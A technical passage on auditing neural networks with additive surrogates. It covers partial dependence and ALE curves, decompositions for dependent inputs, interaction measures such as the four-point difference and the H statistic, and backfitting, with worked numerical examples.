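The main effects are the partial dependence curves. To compute one, the auditor sets xⱼ to a value v in every record, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the network's outputs. If the inputs are independent, the records with xⱼ = v have the same mix of other inputs as the full data set, so this average equals E[F | xⱼ = v]. Subtracting f₀ gives fⱼ. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, point out that an auditor can build the best additive surrogate by adding up the partial dependence curves, without fitting anything. Stretching or shrinking the curves can only make the surrogate worse.

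### Dependent inputs

Real inputs are rarely independent, and dependence changes the best additive approximation even when F stays the same. For example, the product x₁x₂ of two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ has flat partial dependence curves for any ρ, because setting x₁ to v and averaging over x₂ gives v × 0 = 0. But if ρ is positive, x₁ and x₂ tend to have the same sign and similar sizes, so the product tends to be large whenever either input is far from zero. An additive surrogate can capture part of this pattern with a U-shaped curve for each input.

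To find the exact curves, try the constant ρ plus a(x₁² − 1) + a(x₂² − 1). For the best approximation, what remains must average to zero at every value of x₁. Given x₁, the product averages ρx₁² and x₂² − 1 averages ρ²(x₁² − 1), so the condition is

ρ(x₁² − 1) = a(1 + ρ²)(x₁² − 1),

which gives a = ρ/(1 + ρ²). By symmetry the same value works for x₂. These curves have variance 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²), and the product has variance 1 + ρ², so the additive share is

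4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)².

This is 0 for independent inputs, 0.64 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9. At very high correlations x₂ is almost a copy of x₁, so x₁x₂ is almost x₁².

The best curves for the whole network F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ are the earlier straight lines plus these U shapes. The table compares them with the sum of the partial dependence curves, which is x₁ + x₂ plus the average of F.

| Correlation ρ | Best curve for x₁, up to a constant | R² of the best additive approximation | R² of the partial dependence sum |
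|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | x₁ − 0.40x₁² | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0 | x₁ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | x₁ + 0.40x₁² | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | x₁ + 0.50x₁² | 0.996 | 0.68 |

So the partial dependence sum is no longer optimal, and another additive surrogate can have a higher R². This also happens with real data. Across 13 datasets, Selbæk and Hammer found that additive predictors built from other explanation methods beat the partial dependence sum in 48% of comparisons.

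They suggest a test for the problem that takes little computation: refit a coefficient for each partial dependence curve and see whether the fit to new data improves. A clear improvement is evidence of dependence if the curves are otherwise well estimated, but the absence of a clear improvement is only weak evidence of independence. In the example at ρ = 0.5, the best coefficients are still exactly 1, because x₁x₂ is uncorrelated with both x₁ and x₂. Refitting therefore leaves R² at 0.71, although a different pair of curves would reach 0.89.

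Another option is to use the average output among people who actually have a given x₁, which is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₁² at ρ = 0.5. The sum of the two centred curves of this kind also has an R² of 0.71, because each curve includes part of the other input's effect and the sum counts the shared part twice. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, correct for this with a method that subtracts the current curve for x₂ from F, averages what is left at each x₁, then swaps the inputs' roles and repeats. In the example, the coefficient of x₁ goes from 1.5 to 1.125 to 1.03, approaching 1, and that of x₁² goes from 0.5 to 0.406 to 0.400. The error shrinks by a factor of ρ² in each round, so the method is slow when the inputs are strongly correlated. It can fail if one input is a function of the other.

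The best additive approximation for one population can be very poor for another. Suppose an auditor fits the additive surrogate where ρ = 0.5, gets an R² of 0.89, and applies it unchanged where ρ = −0.5. F and each input's mean and variance are the same, but R² drops to −1.07, which is worse than predicting a constant, because the surrogate's curves now bend the wrong way. The R² of the partial dependence sum falls less, from 0.71 to 0, and all of its added error comes from its constant term.

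### A decomposition for dependent inputs

The explicit formulas for the functional ANOVA stop working once the inputs are dependent, because the terms they produce overlap. Giles Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA of 2007, which builds on earlier work by Stone, replaces them with a constrained optimisation problem. It looks for terms that add up to F, and requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own inputs. The interaction f₁₂ must therefore be uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone. The main effects f₁ and f₂ may be correlated with each other. At ρ = 0.5 the running example becomes

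- f₀ = 0.5,
- f₁ = x₁ + 0.4x₁² − 0.4, and the same for x₂,
- f₁₂ = x₁x₂ − 0.4x₁² − 0.4x₂² + 0.3.

With two inputs, the constant and the main effects again add up to the best additive approximation.

Chastaing and colleagues seem to give the wrong reference value for a test case, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with inputs drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions, one of them correlated. Their analytical solution takes x₁x₂ minus its mean as the interaction, with a share of 0.22 of the variance. But that term is correlated with x₁², so it breaks their own constraint. Removing the best multiple of x₁² + x₂² lowers its share to about 0.17, which is also the average estimate in their simulations. They attribute the gap between 0.17 and 0.22 to estimation error, but their estimation procedure seems to have been right.

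The decomposition exists and is unique only under certain conditions on the inputs. Chastaing and colleagues require the joint density to be at least some fixed fraction of the density the inputs would have if they were independent. Correlated normal inputs do not meet this condition. In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) assume only that no group of inputs determines another and that the dependence between groups is not degenerate, which they define through the correlations between functions of each group. Two correlated normal inputs satisfy these conditions whenever their correlation ρ is strictly between −1 and 1.

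Those results did not give explicit formulas for the terms. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit building blocks for each term when the inputs are continuous and scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For a group of inputs S, a building block is a product of polynomials, one for each input in S, divided by the joint density of the inputs in S. Each polynomial integrates to zero between −1 and 1. The average of a block times any function of only some of the inputs in S is zero, as the constraint requires, because the density cancels and the polynomial for each left-out input integrates to zero. Every F with finite variance is a unique weighted sum of these blocks.

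An auditor can then estimate the densities and use queries to F to estimate the weights by least squares. With ten inputs, polynomials up to degree 5 and no groups larger than pairs, there are 1,176 weights. Ferrere and colleagues do not derive how the error in these estimates shrinks as the sample grows. Their theory also assumes that the density stays above some positive number throughout the box spanned by the inputs' ranges. Credit data violate this assumption because some combinations of age and credit history are impossible.

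With three or more dependent inputs, the main effects of the generalised decomposition need not add up to the best additive approximation. As Il Idrissi and colleagues note, the constraint allows an interaction to be correlated with functions of inputs outside it. For example, let the network be F = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal, and let a third input x₃ equal x₁x₂ plus noise with variance 0.25. Assigning all of F to the interaction f₁₂ and setting every main effect to zero satisfies the constraint. But the additive surrogate g = 0.8x₃ has an R² of 0.80, so the best additive approximation does at least that well.

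### Reading the curves

An additive surrogate fitted by least squares estimates the best additive approximation, whether or not that approximation matches the main effects of any decomposition. An auditor should therefore be careful about drawing three inferences from its curves.

A bend in a surrogate's curve may come from an interaction in the network. In the running example, the network's output is a straight line in x₁ for every fixed x₂, yet at ρ = 0.5 the surrogate's curve for x₁ is x₁ + 0.4x₁². This curve slopes downwards below x₁ = −1.25, where about 11% of the population lies, and an auditor who expects the output to rise with x₁ would flag it. The network's slope in x₁ is 1 + x₂, which averages 0.25 among people with x₁ = −1.5. The surrogate's slope there is −0.2, which has the wrong sign for the average person at that point. The curve bends because x₁² helps to predict x₁x₂, so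 including it reduces the squared error. Querying the network with only x₁ changed would show that the flag was a false alarm.

The example with x₃ shows that the additive approximation may also assign a curve to an input that the network never uses. The risk varies with the strength of the dependence between inputs. Ferrere and colleagues simulated a case in which an unused input had correlations below one third with the two used ones. All five standard methods they tested, including two that fit additive models with or without pairwise terms, gave the unused input a contribution near zero.

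A flat curve also does not show that an input is unused. With independent inputs, both curves for x₁x₂ are flat, although changing the sign of either input changes the sign of the output. Card games have the same structure, since knowing a single card does little to help predict the value of a hand. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) found that main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance in a network trained to classify poker hands.

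If an input's partial dependence curve is not flat, the network must use that input, because changing an unused input never changes F. The surrogate's curves do not support this conclusion. But computing a partial dependence curve may involve unlikely or impossible records, so the use it reveals may never matter for a real applicant.

### When more than one set of curves fits

The best additive approximation is unique as a function, but its split into curves may not be. This problem, called concurvity, arises when a curve in one input is equal, or nearly equal, to a sum of curves in the others. Adding that curve to the first input's component and subtracting the sum from the other components then barely changes the predictions. For the network F = x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.99 between standard normal inputs, the surrogate 2x₁ has an R² of 0.995. The surrogate 3x₁ − x₂ still has an R²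 of 0.98, although it reverses the effect of x₂. Fitting to a small sample can easily produce either surrogate by chance.

With categorical inputs, the decomposition may not be unique even with unlimited data. Ferrere and colleagues give an exact formula for a decomposition whatever combinations of inputs occur, but prove uniqueness only when every combination has positive probability. In their simplest counterexample, two yes-or-no inputs are always equal, so a decomposition can assign any effect to either input or divide it between them.

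They also consider two yes-or-no inputs that are never both "yes". Only three combinations occur, and a constant with two main effects can match any three numbers exactly. Every network is therefore additive on such data, including one that adds a huge penalty when both answers are "yes". An auditor would get an R² of 1 and learn nothing about the penalty. Ferrere and colleagues analyse a mushroom dataset whose 22 categorical variables allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, but it has only 8,124 rows. Main effects reproduced their model's outputs almost perfectly on those rows, which is weak evidence that the model is additive on the other combinations.

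No fitting method removes this ambiguity, because the data don't contain the information needed to resolve it. An auditor can choose a convention, such as preferring the fewest inputs, and report it. If the auditor can query F, it is better to test the missing combinations directly, as long as they could occur in future.

### Separating curves from pairwise terms

Some auditors add pairwise terms to an additive surrogate to capture the strongest interactions. This creates a further ambiguity, even when the inputs are independent, because any function of x₁ can move from the pairwise term into the curve for x₁ without changing any prediction. The running example can be written as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with two main effects, or as (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1, with no main effects. For yes-or-no inputs coded 1 and 0, "x₁ and x₂" equals x₁ + x₂ minus "x₁ or x₂", so the same surrogate can seem to contain either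 an "and" interaction or an "or" interaction.

Lengerich and colleagues show that making every term average to zero doesn't settle the matter. At ρ = 0.5, for example,

F = 0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ + 0.5),

and each term after the constant has mean zero. The straight line for x₂ is four times as steep as the one for x₁, even though F treats the two inputs identically.

Their remedy, purification, applies the rule of the functional ANOVA and moves everything that the curves can express into the curves. The algorithm works on surrogates whose terms are tables, such as those built from trees or binned inputs. For each row of a pairwise table, it subtracts the row's weighted mean from the row and adds that mean to the curve for the row's input. It does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until all row and column means are zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into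 the constant. None of these steps changes the surrogate's predictions.

Take the earlier example of a lender's network that adds 1.0 to the log-odds of applicants who are both self-employed and new to the country. A surrogate might show this as a pairwise table with 1.0 in one cell and no main effects. After purification, the constant is 0.05, each trait has a main effect of +0.17 if present and −0.05 if absent, and the pairwise table is:

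| | New to the country | Not new |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | +0.60 | −0.17 |
| Not self-employed | −0.17 | +0.05 |

Purification makes the decomposition unique but not necessarily easier to understand. The original table describes the lender's rule better than the purified curves and table do. The purified curves are the same as those of a purely additive surrogate, so an auditor has to read them together with the pairwise table.

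One pass over the rows and columns is enough if the inputs are independent. Otherwise, subtracting the column means changes the row means, and the algorithm has to repeat. In simulations by Lengerich and colleagues, the first pass moved almost all of what belonged in the main effects. In a model of California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude had placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error.

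The weights in those means come from an input distribution, so the purified curves depend on it as well. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two on surrogates of COMPAS, the reoffending score. The strength of the main effects varied considerably with the choice. (The paper says in one place that some signs changed too, and in another that they did not.)

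In *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, Park, Kong and Kim (2025) instead require each term to average to zero over the separate distribution of each of its inputs, as if the inputs were independent. They warn that individual terms are unstable without some such rule, and report that neural networks built from additive terms have the same problem. In the running example, their rule gives x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ at every correlation, which matches the network's formula. But at ρ = 0.5 the additive part then has an R² of only 0.71 instead of 0.89, and the terms depend on F's outputs for input combinations that may hardly ever occur. Their rule seems preferable for describing F as a function. For predicting F's outputs on a particular population from curves alone, the weights should follow that population's joint input distribution.

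## Measuring how much of a network is additive

The additive share of a network is the R² of its best additive approximation, so no additive surrogate can have a higher R². An auditor who knows this share can tell whether a surrogate's R² is low because the surrogate was fitted poorly or because the network is far from additive.

An auditor can estimate how much of F is additive by fitting a flexible additive model to F's outputs and computing R² on fresh inputs. *midr* (2025) takes this approach, choosing the terms that minimise the "uninterpreted variation ratio", the fraction of F's variation that they miss (1 − R²). Apart from sampling error, the R² from such a fit can only be too low, because no fitted additive model can explain more of F's variation than the best possible one. An R² of 0.95 is therefore good evidence that F is nearly additive on those inputs, but an R² of 0.60 could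 mean either that F has strong interactions or that the fit was bad. To find out which, the auditor has to measure the interactions themselves.

### Scoring the main effects

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes an interaction-strength score that works for any model. The score is the mean squared difference between F and the sum of its main effects, divided by Var(F), so it equals 1 − R² when that sum is used to predict F. The main effects are accumulated local effects (ALE). To compute an ALE curve for an input, the auditor divides the input's range into short intervals. For each record in an interval, the auditor queries F with that input set to each end of the interval, keeping the other inputs fixed, and takes the difference. The auditor then averages the differences within each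 interval and adds up the averages from left to right. Because the input changes only slightly for each record, ALE needs far fewer impossible records than partial dependence does.

The sum of the ALE curves is additive, so it can't fit the network better than the best additive function does. Its interaction-strength score can therefore overstate the interaction remainder but never understate it. For F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlation 0.5, the slope in x₁ is 1 + x₂, which averages 1 + 0.5x₁ at a given x₁. This makes the ALE curve x₁ + 0.25x₁², while the best additive curve is x₁ + 0.40x₁². The score is 0.13 of the variance, and the true remainder is 0.11. With partial dependence curves, the score would be 0.29.

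### The four-point difference

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, measures interactions without estimating any curves. Take two records x and x̃ and swap their values of input i. Write x⁽ⁱ⁾ for x with its new value and x̃⁽ⁱ⁾ for x̃ with its new value. The four-point difference is

Qᵢ(x, x̃) = F(x) − F(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − F(x̃⁽ⁱ⁾) + F(x̃).

If F is additive and two loan applicants swap incomes, one output rises by as much as the other falls, so Qᵢ is zero. Conversely, if Qᵢ is zero for every input and every pair of points, and all combinations of values are allowed, then F is additive. In the running example, Q₁ = (x₁ − x̃₁)(x₂ − x̃₂).

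The usual measure of interaction in calculus is the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, the rate at which the slope in x₁ changes with x₂. It fails for the many networks that use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Such a network is made of linear pieces joined at creases. Within a piece every slope is constant, so the mixed derivative is zero, and at a crease it doesn't exist. A test that computed it at random points would therefore find no interaction in any ReLU network.

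The four-point difference avoids this problem because its points can lie on different pieces. For example, if F = max(0, x₁ + x₂), x = (1, 1) and x̃ = (−1, −1), then F is 2 at x, 0 at x̃, and 0 at both hybrids, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so Q₁ = 2. Raising x₁ from −1 to 1 adds 2 to the output when x₂ is 1 and nothing when x₂ is −1. If all four points lie on one piece, Q₁ is zero, so the auditor has to average over many pairs.

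With independent inputs, the mean square of Qᵢ has a simple meaning. Let I be the sum of all the interaction terms in the functional ANOVA that involve input i, and let Vᵢ be its variance. The other terms cancel from Qᵢ. Terms without input i are the same at x and x⁽ⁱ⁾, and at x̃ and x̃⁽ⁱ⁾. The main effect of input i is the same at x and x̃⁽ⁱ⁾, and at x̃ and x⁽ⁱ⁾. That leaves

Qᵢ = I(x) − I(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − I(x̃⁽ⁱ⁾) + I(x̃).

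Because the inputs are independent, the hybrids have the same distribution as the real records, so each of these four values has variance Vᵢ. Any two of the four points share only input i, or only the other inputs, or nothing. In every case the two values of I are uncorrelated, because each term in I averages to zero over any one of its inputs. The variances therefore add:

E[Qᵢ²] = 4Vᵢ.

In the running example, (x₁ − x̃₁)² and (x₂ − x̃₂)² both average 2, so E[Q₁²] = 4, and the interaction x₁x₂ does have variance 1. An auditor can also fix x and average Qᵢ itself over many partners x̃. Di Cecco shows that this gives I(x), the part of one applicant's score that comes from interactions with input i.

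These measurements put limits on the additive share. The sum of the Vᵢ counts each pairwise interaction twice and each larger one more often, so the total interaction variance is at most half that sum. It is also at least as large as the largest Vᵢ. It follows that

1 − Σ E[Qᵢ²]/(8 Var(F)) ≤ additive share ≤ 1 − max E[Qᵢ²]/(4 Var(F)).

Suppose Var(F) is 1 and E[Qᵢ²] is 0.4 for income, debts and payment record and zero for every other input. The additive share is then between 0.85, if the three inputs interact only in pairs, and 0.90, if they have a single three-way interaction. With ten inputs and 1,000 pairs of records, the calculation takes 22,000 queries, because it reuses each pair's two original outputs for all ten inputs.

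These results do not hold for dependent inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, E[Q₁²] in the running example is 10.5, so the formula would give an interaction variance of 2.6, but the best additive approximation misses a variance of only 0.02. The two variances differ because the hybrids combine values of x₁ and x₂ that hardly ever occur together, and F's interaction is large at those combinations. A high four-point score alongside a faithful additive surrogate therefore suggests that the surrogate will fail if the population changes.

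### Finding which inputs interact

The best-known measure for a particular pair of inputs is the H statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built from partial dependence. Let Fⱼ and Fₖ be the centred partial dependence curves of two inputs and Fⱼₖ their joint partial dependence, the average output when both are fixed. Then

H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ]² / Σ F²ⱼₖ,

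where both sums run over the records. In the running example with independent inputs, H² is 1/3.

H² measures an interaction relative to the joint effect of the same two inputs, and that joint effect may be tiny. For F = x₃ + 0.01x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, H² for x₁ and x₂ is 1, the value for a pure interaction, yet the interaction makes up 0.01% of the variance. Friedman and Popescu point out this limitation and suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model when importance matters. The limitation showed up in practice when Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, trained boosted trees on simulated data whose formula has one interaction, between x₁ and x₂. The H statistic failed to detect that interaction and was highest for two pairs of inputs that don't appear in the formula.

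*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, says that H ranges from 0 to 1 and has no critical values for deciding when it is large. That range holds only for independent inputs. For F = (x₁ − x₂)² with correlation 0.5, H² is 2.5, because the interaction −2x₁x₂ varies more across real records than F does.

To judge whether a value of H is large, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model to the outcomes, create artificial outcomes from it by shuffling its errors, retrain the full model on these, and compute H again. In a simulation with 100 inputs, ten such runs were enough to correctly identify one three-way and one two-way interaction. Outside auditors usually can't use this procedure because they can't retrain the network. The procedure also tests for interactions in the process that generated the outcomes, and a model can contain interactions that this process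 lacks. When inputs are strongly correlated, even an accurate model may use an interaction in place of a nonlinear effect of a single input. A data scientist may want to discard such interactions as spurious, but an auditor has to report them because they affect applicants' scores.

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) also describes an interaction's shape. It starts from the same local differences as ALE. Among records with nearly the same x₁, the effect of a small change in x₁ can vary only because of interactions. For F = x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, so at a fixed x₁ it varies only with x₂. Within each interval of x₁, SAILS fits an additive model that predicts the slope from the other inputs. If the model's curve for an input isn't flat, that input interacts with x₁, and comparing the input's curves across intervals shows the interaction's form.

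In simulations with 1,000 records, SAILS separated five interacting inputs from three irrelevant ones with few errors, even when one irrelevant input had a correlation of 0.85 with x₁. Classifying the interactions was harder. SAILS classified them perfectly when the inputs were independent and the interactions pairwise, but its test for whether an interaction is a product of two curves failed under strong correlation or three-way interactions.

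SAILS uses significance tests to identify interactions. These tests assume random noise, but F has no noise, so Heiß and colleagues treat the p-values as a rule of thumb. With enough records, even a trivial interaction will probably pass. When they applied SAILS to boosted trees that predict electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, all six other inputs passed the test for interacting with solar radiation, and the weakest had a p-value below one in a billion. The auditor still needs to measure the size of each interaction, for example by the variance a pairwise term adds to the surrogate.

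### Training the interactions away

Di Cecco devised the four-point difference mainly as a training penalty. Training minimises the network's squared error plus λ times the average of Qᵢ², so a larger λ pushes the network towards additivity. In the main experiment, a network with 64 hidden units predicted California house values from eight inputs, and Di Cecco averaged three runs for each λ.

| Penalty λ | Average of Qᵢ² | Test mean squared error | Typical error in house value |
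|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 | $60,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 | $61,500 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 | $65,000 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.470 | $68,600 |

At λ = 0.1, the network loses 91% of its interactions, as measured by this statistic, and its test error rises by only 0.008. Removing the remaining interactions raises the error much more. On a small wine-quality dataset, a moderate penalty improved accuracy in all ten runs, so some of the interactions there were due to overfitting.

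An interaction's initial size was a poor guide to whether the network needed it. In one California run, the penalty cut the interactions involving longitude, initially among the largest, by a factor of about 1,500. It cut those involving average household occupancy, initially the smallest, by a factor of 6, leaving them the largest. Across twenty runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between an input's initial and final interactions averaged 0.25.

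For an audit, the main limitation is that the penalty produces a different network. If F is already in use, knowing that a more additive network would predict nearly as well doesn't make F easier to summarise. Di Cecco infers that there are nearly additive networks close by that compute almost the same function, but the test error can't establish this, because it measures how far each network's predictions are from house values, not from the other network's predictions. With such different four-point scores, the two networks must disagree on some of the swapped records. The result is more useful for advising the lender, who could retrain with a small penalty to get a model that is easier to audit.

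The evidence is also narrow, because the series of penalties in the table covers one dataset and one small architecture. Columns such as rooms per household have a few extreme values, which dominate the average of Qᵢ². The California inputs are also strongly dependent on one another, so the 0.855 is weak evidence of the additive share. Ferrere and colleagues trained another network on the same housing data and reproduced 88% of its variance from main effects alone.

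### Rebuilding models from their explanations

Selbæk and Hammer provide broader evidence on how additive trained models are. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, you should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turned partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME explanations into one curve per input, added up each method's curves, and measured the R² of the sum against the model's predictions on held-out records. Partial dependence and ALE already produce curves. For SHAP and LIME, they sorted each input's values into 20 bins and averaged the contributions the method assigned to that input in each bin.

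The study covers 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic ones and four model families: random forests, gradient boosting, support vector machines and multilayer perceptrons (fully connected neural networks). Each model was retrained on 20 random splits of the data. In the table, "refitted" means that each curve was multiplied by its own constant, fitted by least squares, without changing the curve's shape. The figures are averages over the real datasets.

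| Source of the curves | R², all models | R² after refitting, all models | R² after refitting, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.816 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.837 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | not given |

LIME gains most from refitting because its local models shrink their coefficients, which makes its curves too flat. SHAP's lead over partial dependence seems to come from dependence between inputs. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets but worse on all five synthetic designs with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average. This agrees with the theorem that partial dependence curves are optimal when inputs are independent.

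Almost half of the predictors built from the other three methods beat the partial dependence sum on the real data, so an auditor who reports that sum's R² as the additive share will often understate the share.

On synthetic data, the refitting gain for neural networks stayed within 0.3% of zero when the inputs were independent, however strong the interactions. It rose to 2.4% of R² at an input correlation of 0.30, 18% at 0.60 and 59% at 0.85. For random forests, it was negative under independence and reached only 3.9% at 0.85, so the same gain indicates different degrees of input dependence for different kinds of model. Selbæk and Hammer suggest the difference arises because networks extrapolate wildly to the unlikely records that partial dependence creates, while a forest's outputs stay within the range it learned, but they didn't test this explanation.

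They also say that not refitting the curves lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at correlations typical of real tables. Their results on the real datasets suggest a larger loss, since refitting raises the partial dependence score there from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. The 1% to 2% figure matches the synthetic designs with correlations of 0.2 to 0.3, and real inputs are probably more dependent than that.

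In the last experiment, Selbæk and Hammer tested six measures of explanation quality. They damaged the curves by adding noise or by shuffling each curve's values along its axis, then checked how often each measure gave the intact version a better score. R² against the model did so in 97% of comparisons and faithfulness correlation in 98%, a difference too small to separate them. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, did so in 96%.

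The other three had serious failures. Infidelity, which checks whether an explanation predicts the effect of small random changes, handled noise reasonably well but scored the intact curves better than shuffled ones only 35% of the time. Complexity and sparseness scored the intact curves better in about a third of all comparisons, worse than chance. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, and noise tends to exaggerate a few inputs at random. An auditor shouldn't take a good score on either as evidence that a surrogate is faithful.

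### How additive networks on tabular data are

Every rebuilt predictor is additive, so its R² is a lower bound on the additive share, apart from sampling error. Based on the refitted SHAP curves, the average additive share of the neural networks is at least 0.84. Ferrere and colleagues found similar results. Main effects alone reproduced 94% of the variance of a network trained on census incomes and 89% for one that predicts the critical temperature of superconductors. For their networks on bicycle rentals, electrical grids and diabetes, they report only fits that allow pairwise terms, with an R² of 0.91 to 0.99, so the networks for which they report main effects alone may be the more additive ones.

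A typical network trained on a table of measurements therefore seems to be mostly additive, with perhaps a tenth or a sixth of its variance left over. An additive surrogate with an R² of 0.84 still has a typical error of 40% of the standard deviation of F, so it is good enough to describe overall tendencies but unsafe for individual decisions. Averages also hide exceptions, such as the poker-hand network, which is almost all interaction. Selbæk and Hammer left out one dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one of its models that the failure dominated the averages.

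They computed their classifiers' scores on probabilities rather than log-odds because forests often output a probability of exactly 0 or 1, for which the log-odds are infinite. Replacing the infinite log-odds with a large finite number produced an R² of −2.11 in one case. Networks rarely output exact zeros and ones, so an auditor can measure the additive share on log-odds, but the figures may differ from those for probabilities.

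### Why the figures don't apply to images or text

All these datasets are tables in which each column has a fixed meaning. More income tends to have a similar effect on most applicants' scores, so a curve for income captures much of its effect. In an image, a single pixel has no fixed meaning of this kind. For example, a network might detect an edge by checking whether two neighbouring black-or-white pixels differ. If black and white are equally common, the value of one pixel doesn't help predict the output, so the additive share is zero. This remains true when neighbouring pixels usually match, as they do in photographs.

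Negation in language has the same structure. Suppose a network scores "good" and "not bad" as +1 and "bad" and "not good" as −1. If the four phrases are equally common, neither the adjective nor the presence of "not" has any effect on average. The additive share is again zero, even though the network follows a simple rule in which "not" reverses the sign of the adjective's score.

Real image and text networks may have some additive structure, but the tabular results give no estimate of how much. An additive surrogate's curves would be of little use to an auditor anyway, because it needs one for each input, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

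## Fitting an additive surrogate

The additive share sets a ceiling on fidelity, and how close a surrogate gets to it depends on how the auditor fits the curves and on which inputs. The procedure that Tan and colleagues use is short. The auditor draws n inputs, runs the network on each one and records the output, in log-odds if F is a classifier. The auditor then chooses the constant and the curves that minimise

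(1/n) Σ (F(xᵢ) − c − h₁(xᵢ₁) − … − hₚ(xᵢₚ))²,

and measures fidelity on inputs kept out of the fit. This takes one query per input. Partial dependence curves are much more expensive. With 25 grid values and 300 background records, the settings of Selbæk and Hammer, a single curve takes 7,500 queries.

The minimisation needs some restriction on the curves. If every applicant has a different income, an income curve that can take any shape will pass through all n outputs exactly but be useless for the next applicant. The fitting methods differ mainly in how they restrict the curves. The choice of restriction matters only for inputs with many values, since the curve for a yes-or-no input is just two points.

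### Penalised splines

A spline is a chain of cubic polynomials joined so smoothly that the joins are invisible. To stop it from following every wiggle in the sample, the auditor adds a penalty on curvature to the sum of squared errors:

λ₁ ∫ h₁″(v)² dv + … + λₚ ∫ hₚ″(v)² dv.

A very large λⱼ makes the curve for input j a straight line, and a λⱼ of zero lets it bend freely. Each spline is a weighted sum of fixed functions, so for given λs, solving one system of linear equations gives the weights for all the curves. Tan and colleagues chose the λs by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the sample and keeping the λs whose fitted curves predict it best.

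Smoothing makes sense even though the network's outputs contain no random noise, because an additive model can't represent interactions, so they act like noise in the fit. For example, two applicants with the same income can get different scores because of an interaction, and the additive model can't capture that difference.

A spline uses one λ for the whole range of an input, so it suits curves that are about equally smooth everywhere. If the network has learned a sharp cut-off, such as a jump in risk when repayments reach 40% of income, a spline tends to turn the jump into a ramp. Lowering λ sharpens the jump but adds wiggles elsewhere.

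### Backfitting

Backfitting updates one curve at a time, like the method of Chastaing and colleagues for dependent inputs. Take eight loan applicants and two yes-or-no inputs that tend to occur together:

| Applicants | Missed payment | High debts | Network's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | no | −3.1 |
| 1 | yes | no | −1.9 |
| 1 | no | yes | −2.7 |
| 3 | yes | yes | −0.7 |

The constant is the average output, −2.0. Subtracting it leaves −1.1, +0.1, −0.7 and +1.3.

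In round one, the auditor starts with missed payments. The four applicants without a missed payment average (3 × −1.1 − 0.7)/4 = −1.0, and the four with a missed payment average +1.0. These two numbers are the first version of the curve. Subtracting them leaves remainders of −0.1, −0.9, +0.3 and +0.3. The auditor averages these by debt level, which gives (3 × −0.1 − 0.9)/4 = −0.3 for low debts and +0.3 for high debts.

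The first curve is too steep because it includes part of the effect of debts. So in round two the auditor goes back to the centred outputs and subtracts only the debts curve, leaving −0.8, +0.4, −1.0 and +1.0. Averaging these by missed payments gives a new curve with values −0.85 and +0.85. The auditor then subtracts only this new curve from the centred outputs and averages by debts, which gives −0.375 and +0.375.

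| | Missed payment | High debts | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 0 | 0 | 1.150 |
| After round one | ±1.0 | ±0.3 | 0.060 |
| After round two | ±0.85 | ±0.375 | 0.032 |
| Limit | ±0.8 | ±0.4 | 0.030 |

The error of 0.030 that remains in the limit comes from the interaction. A missed payment adds 2.0 to the network's log-odds for people with high debts and 1.2 for everyone else.

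For an input with many values, the auditor replaces the averages with a smoother, such as a spline or a local average. Hiabu, Mammen and Meyer (2022), in *Local linear smoothing in additive models as data projection*, explain the procedure geometrically. Averaging by one input projects the outputs onto the functions of that input, meaning that it finds the closest such function. The update for curve k is

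hₖ ← Pₖ(F) − F̄ − Σ Pₖ(hⱼ),

where Pₖ is the projection onto functions of input k, F̄ is the average output and the sum runs over the other curves. Hiabu and colleagues show that the updates converge from any starting curves to the closest additive approximation, under mild conditions. Each part of an input's range needs at least two nearby records with different values, and no input may be an exact linear combination of the others.

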